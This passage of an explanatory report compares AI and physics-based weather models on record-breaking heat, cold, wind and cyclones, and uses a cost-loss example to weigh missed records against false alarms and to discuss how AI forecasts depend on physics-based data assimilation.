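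Training on cyclone records seems to explain why some AI models forecast intensity better than others. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), ECMWF's AI model also forecast tracks very well in 2025, better than its physics-based model, but had essentially no skill in forecasting intensity.

The lead in track forecasts continued into 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific than the official forecasts and every other publicly available model.

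Much of this evidence comes from people who know the model well. James Franklin, the retired NHC forecaster who supplied Local 10's figures, is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, and so is Hogsett, according to the citation Google provides. The centre's verification report and the TCBench results support the same conclusion, though, and Google has released the model so that others can test it.

### The wind records in the April study

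The storm studies support the April study's finding on wind, which also held with different reference data. Dacre and colleagues used a different method and found the same weakness in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly in storms over the sea, which the April study left out.

The forecast winds were too weak on average across a whole winter of storms, most of them presumably well short of any record. This makes extrapolation a less likely explanation for the shortfall, because a soft cap on forecasts near the old record would not weaken the winds of ordinary storms. Blurring of narrow wind bands fits better, and it would also make the shortfall largest where the wind is strongest, as the April study found for records.

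The April study may understate how far the AI forecasts were below the real wind speeds, because Zhang and colleagues mainly compared them with ERA5, which already smooths out the strongest winds.

Google DeepMind's cyclone model shows that neural networks do not inevitably underestimate cyclone winds. But its results are averages over whole seasons, and its training data include decades of very strong cyclones. When Sun and colleagues removed such storms from FourCastNet's training data, FourCastNet could no longer forecast them. The seasonal averages do not show how well DeepMind's model would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

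## What the evidence means for extreme-weather warnings

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it remains "vital to fund and run" physics-based and AI weather models in parallel, and to keep testing both on the most damaging weather. They write that AI models need further testing and development before anyone relies on them alone for early warnings or disaster management.

The researchers worry that AI forecasts may be too mild. According to Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, if a model underestimates a coming record by several degrees, a weather service may warn people too late or not at all. Fischer told Tandon the study was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models "too quickly".

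The study tested only single-valued AI forecasts, and AI ensembles have since beaten the IFS ensemble on record heat in most tests. These results weaken one reason for the advice, but there are others, including the AI models' need for physics-based starting data.

### How the press reported the advice

Most coverage passed on the advice to use both kinds of model, but some of it overstated the finding. heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models* lists record precipitation among the events on which AI did worse, although the study did not examine precipitation. The article also presents WeatherNext 2, which the researchers did not test, as an example of a strong AI model. It then immediately reports the weakness on records, so a reader could easily think that WeatherNext 2 was part of the study.

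The headline of Dumé's article refers to "extreme weather events" in general, which include the moderate extremes that AI models often forecast as well as or better than physics-based models.

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues propose that weather services run both kinds of model now and that researchers develop hybrid models for the future. *What Type of Weather Model is Better at Predicting Extreme Weather Events?* merges these two proposals into a single suggestion of a hybrid approach.

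Tandon also asked scientists outside the study about its results. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University said the three AI models belonged to an "older generation", but he still took the results as a reason not to rely too heavily on AI. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne said the results justified continuing to use physics-based models despite their "tremendous computational costs".

### The AI models that weather services run

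ECMWF made its AI model, the AIFS, operational in February 2025. For ECMWF, "operational" means the forecasts are openly available and staff support them around the clock. An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. Both versions run alongside the physics-based IFS, and ECMWF upgraded all three on 12 May 2026.

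The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the US National Weather Service, introduced three AI-based global forecast systems in December 2025. One of them, HGEFS, combines AI forecasts with physics-based ones.

| Centre | System | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single | AI, one forecast |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS | AI ensemble |
| NOAA | AIGFS | AI, one forecast |
| NOAA | AIGEFS | AI ensemble |
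| NOAA | HGEFS | AIGEFS combined with the physics-based ensemble GEFS |
| German Meteorological Service | AICON | AI |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | GEML | AI |

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe AIGFS as an AI emulator of GFS, NOAA's physics-based global model. NOAA built it by further training a Google DeepMind model. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the AI ensemble, AIGEFS, extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours in early tests compared with the physics-based ensemble, GEFS. HGEFS, which combines the two, consistently beat both. The announcement gives no separate results for record-breaking weather.

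Ben Bouallègue and colleagues list the German and Canadian models among the real-time AI forecasts that national centres now produce. They cite this growing choice as one reason ECMWF no longer needs to run outside models such as GraphCast.

### Whether services are retiring physics-based models

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, goes much further in his opinion column *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*. He writes that weather services "are starting to retire" their expensive physics-based systems because AI is so good and so cheap, but he names no service that has done so.

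ECMWF's and NOAA's pages do not support the claim. ECMWF dropped HRES as a separate product in May 2026, but only because it duplicated the ensemble's control run, which continues. ECMWF states in *Newsletter No 187* (2026) that its objective is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both approaches.

ECMWF plans to keep developing its physics-based model, the IFS. At its 2026 user meeting, it presented a technical upgrade for the second quarter of 2027 and a larger scientific one after its next supercomputer arrives (ECMWF, 2026). It described the IFS as the only system that can currently supply the full range of forecast products at the detail users need. The AIFS ensemble has a grid of about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS.

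In November 2026, NOAA retired the North American Mesoscale system (NAM), a physics-based regional model that had run since about 2005 (Wulfeck, 2026, *NOAA shuts down a longtime and at times controversial model*). But its replacement, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, is also physics-based. It covers North America with a 3-kilometre grid and produces a new forecast every hour (NOAA, 2026).

The choices of two centres cannot settle the question for every national service, and their plans may change. ECMWF is also developing AI systems that would work without any physics-based component, partly to make forecasts faster and more accurate and to be less exposed to changes in the supercomputer market. If that work succeeds, the case for keeping the physics-based system will be weaker.

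### From model output to a warning

A raw forecast from HRES or GraphCast is only one input to a warning. Forecasters use ensembles to estimate how likely dangerous weather is, correct known errors statistically, and compare several models with the latest observations. They then decide whether to warn, and they can reject a model's forecast for, say, a valley where they know it predicts temperatures that are too low.

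The ensemble in NOAA's new regional system runs on a 3-kilometre grid and gives the chance of local events such as severe hail or a flash flood, which is more useful to emergency managers than a single rainfall figure. In Europe, the flood forecasts of the Copernicus Emergency Management Service show AIFS Single as a line over the range of the IFS ensemble, so forecasters can see where the two disagree. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that hurricane forecasters are also increasingly using AI.

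With these steps, the errors in the April study would not pass unchanged into warnings. But the steps offer less protection for records than for ordinary weather, because a statistical correction learns from past cases, and few or none resemble a large record. Forecasters may also be more confident when models agree, which is misleading if they are looking at five AI models trained on ERA5 that all share an error. Comparing those models with a physics-based forecast can reveal a disagreement, though the physics-based forecast can be wrong too, as the IFS ensemble was about London in July 2022.

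### Weighing missed records against false alarms

Whether HRES or GraphCast is more useful for warnings also depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a city takes precautions, such as opening cooling centres, whenever a forecast passes the old heat record. Each time it acts, it pays *C*. If a record falls and the city has not acted, it loses *L*. For each record that occurs,

average cost = *C* × alarms per record + *L* × share of records missed

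The rates published by Biegert and colleagues for 2022 give

HRES: 1.521 × *C* + 0.469 × *L*

GraphCast: 0.599 × *C* + 0.699 × *L*

The two costs are equal when 0.922 × *C* = 0.230 × *L*, so HRES is cheaper if a missed record (*L*) costs more than about four times as much as acting (*C*). The threshold is about four because about one in four of the extra alarms from HRES is right.

The next table assumes that a missed record costs €100,000. It includes Aurora, the most selective of the AI models on heat.

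| Cost of acting once | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora | Never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €62,100 | €75,900 | €77,000 | €100,000 |
| €25,000 | €84,900 | €84,900 | €82,700 | €100,000 |
| €40,000 | €107,700 | €93,900 | €88,400 | €100,000 |
| €60,000 | €138,200 | €105,900 | €96,000 | €100,000 |

With all three models available, HRES is the cheapest choice until *C* reaches about 23% of *L*. Aurora is cheapest from there to about 70%, and above that, never acting is cheapest. GraphCast is never the cheapest choice. With one heat record in 1,100 readings, as in 2020, taking precautions all the time is cheaper than waiting for a forecast when *C* is below roughly 1/2,300 of *L*.

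HRES has a wider advantage over GraphCast for cold and wind records. For cold records, acting on HRES is cheaper until *C* reaches about 45% of *L*. For wind records, it is cheaper whenever acting on either forecast is worthwhile.

Many public warnings protect lives at a modest cost, so *C* is often small compared with *L*, which favours HRES in the example. Biegert and colleagues accept that their threshold-weighted score may not suit users for whom a miss is worse than a false alarm.

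The example simplifies a lot, though:

- Acting prevents the whole loss, and every missed record causes the same loss. In reality, a January record of 14 °C harms nobody, and a summer record broken by 4 °C can kill many people.
- The city decides separately for each grid cell and each reading. A real city would open its cooling centres once for a five-day heatwave.
- A day just below the record counts as a false alarm, even if it is nearly as dangerous.
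- False alarms cost only *C*. They may also lead people to ignore later warnings.
- The rates combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead and use HRES-fc0 as the reference, which favours HRES.

### Changing the alarm threshold

If the city knows that GraphCast's forecasts are too cool on the hottest days, it can also act when a forecast is below the record but within, say, 1 °C of it. This would catch more records but also cause more false alarms. If GraphCast then caught as many records as HRES with fewer false alarms, it would be more useful than HRES however much acting costs.

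The evidence conflicts on whether a better threshold could close much of the gap between the two models. Biegert and colleagues found similar amounts of information in both, which suggests that it could. HRES does better on the April study's precision-recall curves, but these do not rule out that setting a separate threshold for each place would work.

An ensemble makes the choice simpler, because the city can compare its costs directly with the probability of a record, *p*. Acting costs *C*, and not acting costs *p* × *L* on average, so the city should act when

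*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If a missed record costs a city ten times as much as acting, the city should act once the probability of a record reaches 10%, long before a record becomes the most likely outcome. A single forecast that exceeds the record only when a record is likely would warn the city too late.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. The calibration results of Wessel and colleagues for 2022 suggest that a city following it would have acted on record heat too rarely with the raw IFS ensemble, too often with the corrected one, and about as often as it should with the AI ensembles.

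### Why AI models still need physics-based systems

A weather service that preferred AI forecasts for every warning would, for now, still need physics-based systems. ECMWF told its users in 2026 that the AIFS has "a hard dependency on 4D-Var", the centre's data assimilation method. The AIFS ensemble starts from the same state as the IFS control run, on a coarser grid. The small changes that distinguish its members also come from ECMWF's physics-based methods, according to *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

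The training data come from the same source. ECMWF trained the current AIFS ensemble on ERA5 and its own operational analyses up to the end of 2024, and notes that it used no direct observations. It is producing ERA5's successor, ERA6, with a version of the IFS. ERA6 will cover more than 75 years, and ECMWF expects the first data at the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

This dependence can make AI forecasts worse even when the physics-based system improves. Before the May 2026 upgrade, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran AI models for two months from both the old and the new starting states. The upgrade made the IFS forecasts more accurate. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed, but GraphCast, Aurora and the older AIFS got worse. These three had received extra training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which made them more accurate but also more sensitive to changes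 in those analyses. GraphCast's six-day forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the upgrade changed how the IFS handles sea ice.

ECMWF restored the AIFS's skill only by training it further on data from the new system. A weather service that uses AI for warnings therefore has to retest its models, and perhaps retrain them, whenever the centre that supplies the starting state changes its software.

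AI forecasts depend on physics-based modelling mainly for data assimilation, which needs physics-based forecasts only a few hours long. In principle, a centre could keep its assimilation system and use AI for the ten-day forecast. This dependence is therefore a strong argument for funding physics-based modelling, but a weaker one for running a full physics-based forecast every day. The reasons for running the daily forecast have to be its accuracy, its finer detail and the fact that its errors differ from those of AI forecasts.

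ECMWF is also trying to remove the need for assimilation. Its AI-DOP system learns from past observations to predict future ones, starting directly from measurements by satellites, weather stations and other instruments. In *From observations to forecasts*, published on 3 November 2026, the team describes getting the system to run in real time and reports that its forecasts can capture significant weather events. At the user meeting earlier in the year, ECMWF had called independent AI systems "not yet operationally proven".

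### How fast to adopt AI

If AI ensembles give better probabilities of record heat, a weather service that is slow to adopt them will issue worse warnings until it does. ECMWF compares the gain in skill from the AIFS to about ten years of ordinary research and development. In NOAA's announcement, its administrator, Neil Jacobs, argued that the AI models improve forecasts of large-scale weather and tropical storm tracks, and deliver them sooner and at much lower cost. He did not claim an improvement for storm intensity, which many AI models forecast less well.

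Mukunda acknowledges that low cost matters especially for countries that cannot afford a supercomputer. The AIFS ensemble runs on one graphics processor in less than a minute. Those figures exclude the computing needed to produce the forecast's starting state, for which a country that runs only an AI model still relies on another centre's physics-based assimilation system.

AI forecasts take little computing power, so they also make much larger ensembles possible. This would help users who need to act on small probabilities. If a record has a 2% chance, there is a 36% chance that no member of a 50-member ensemble will show it, even if the model is perfect. With 1,000 members, the ensemble would almost always put the chance between 1% and 3%. But extra members do not help if the model produces such records too rarely.

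Mukunda's stronger argument is that weather services could cut the staff and systems that catch errors because AI does well on most days. He compares AI forecasts to Value at Risk, a measure of possible losses that banks relied on before the 2008 financial crisis. It worked well in normal markets, so banks and regulators built their systems around it, but it failed when house prices moved in a way they had not before. Good average scores do not resolve this concern, because there are too few of the largest records to test forecasts of them properly.

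He also cites the view of Rose Yu of the University of California, San Diego, that AI models miss rare events without indicating any uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of single-valued forecasts, whether from GraphCast or HRES. It applies less to ensembles, which are designed to show uncertainty.

*AI and climate modeling update* (Schmidt, 2026) describes a comparison in which AI models of the atmosphere worked well on short forecasts but gave mostly unreliable results when researchers warmed the whole ocean. A forecast for next week is a much easier test, because it starts from the current ocean temperature and the climate changes little in a week. The result is still a reason to keep retraining AI weather models as the climate warms.

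Averaging an AI ensemble with a physics-based one can also improve on the AI forecast, even if the physics-based ensemble is less accurate. If the two ensembles' average forecasts have equally large errors, no overall bias and an error correlation of 0.6, the average of the two has an error about 11% smaller than either alone. At the same correlation, it would still be more accurate than the AI forecast if the physics-based errors were up to about 23% larger than the AI errors. These numbers are illustrative, but the same effect may explain why NOAA's combined ensemble did best. No one has yet published a test of whether it also does best on record-breaking events.
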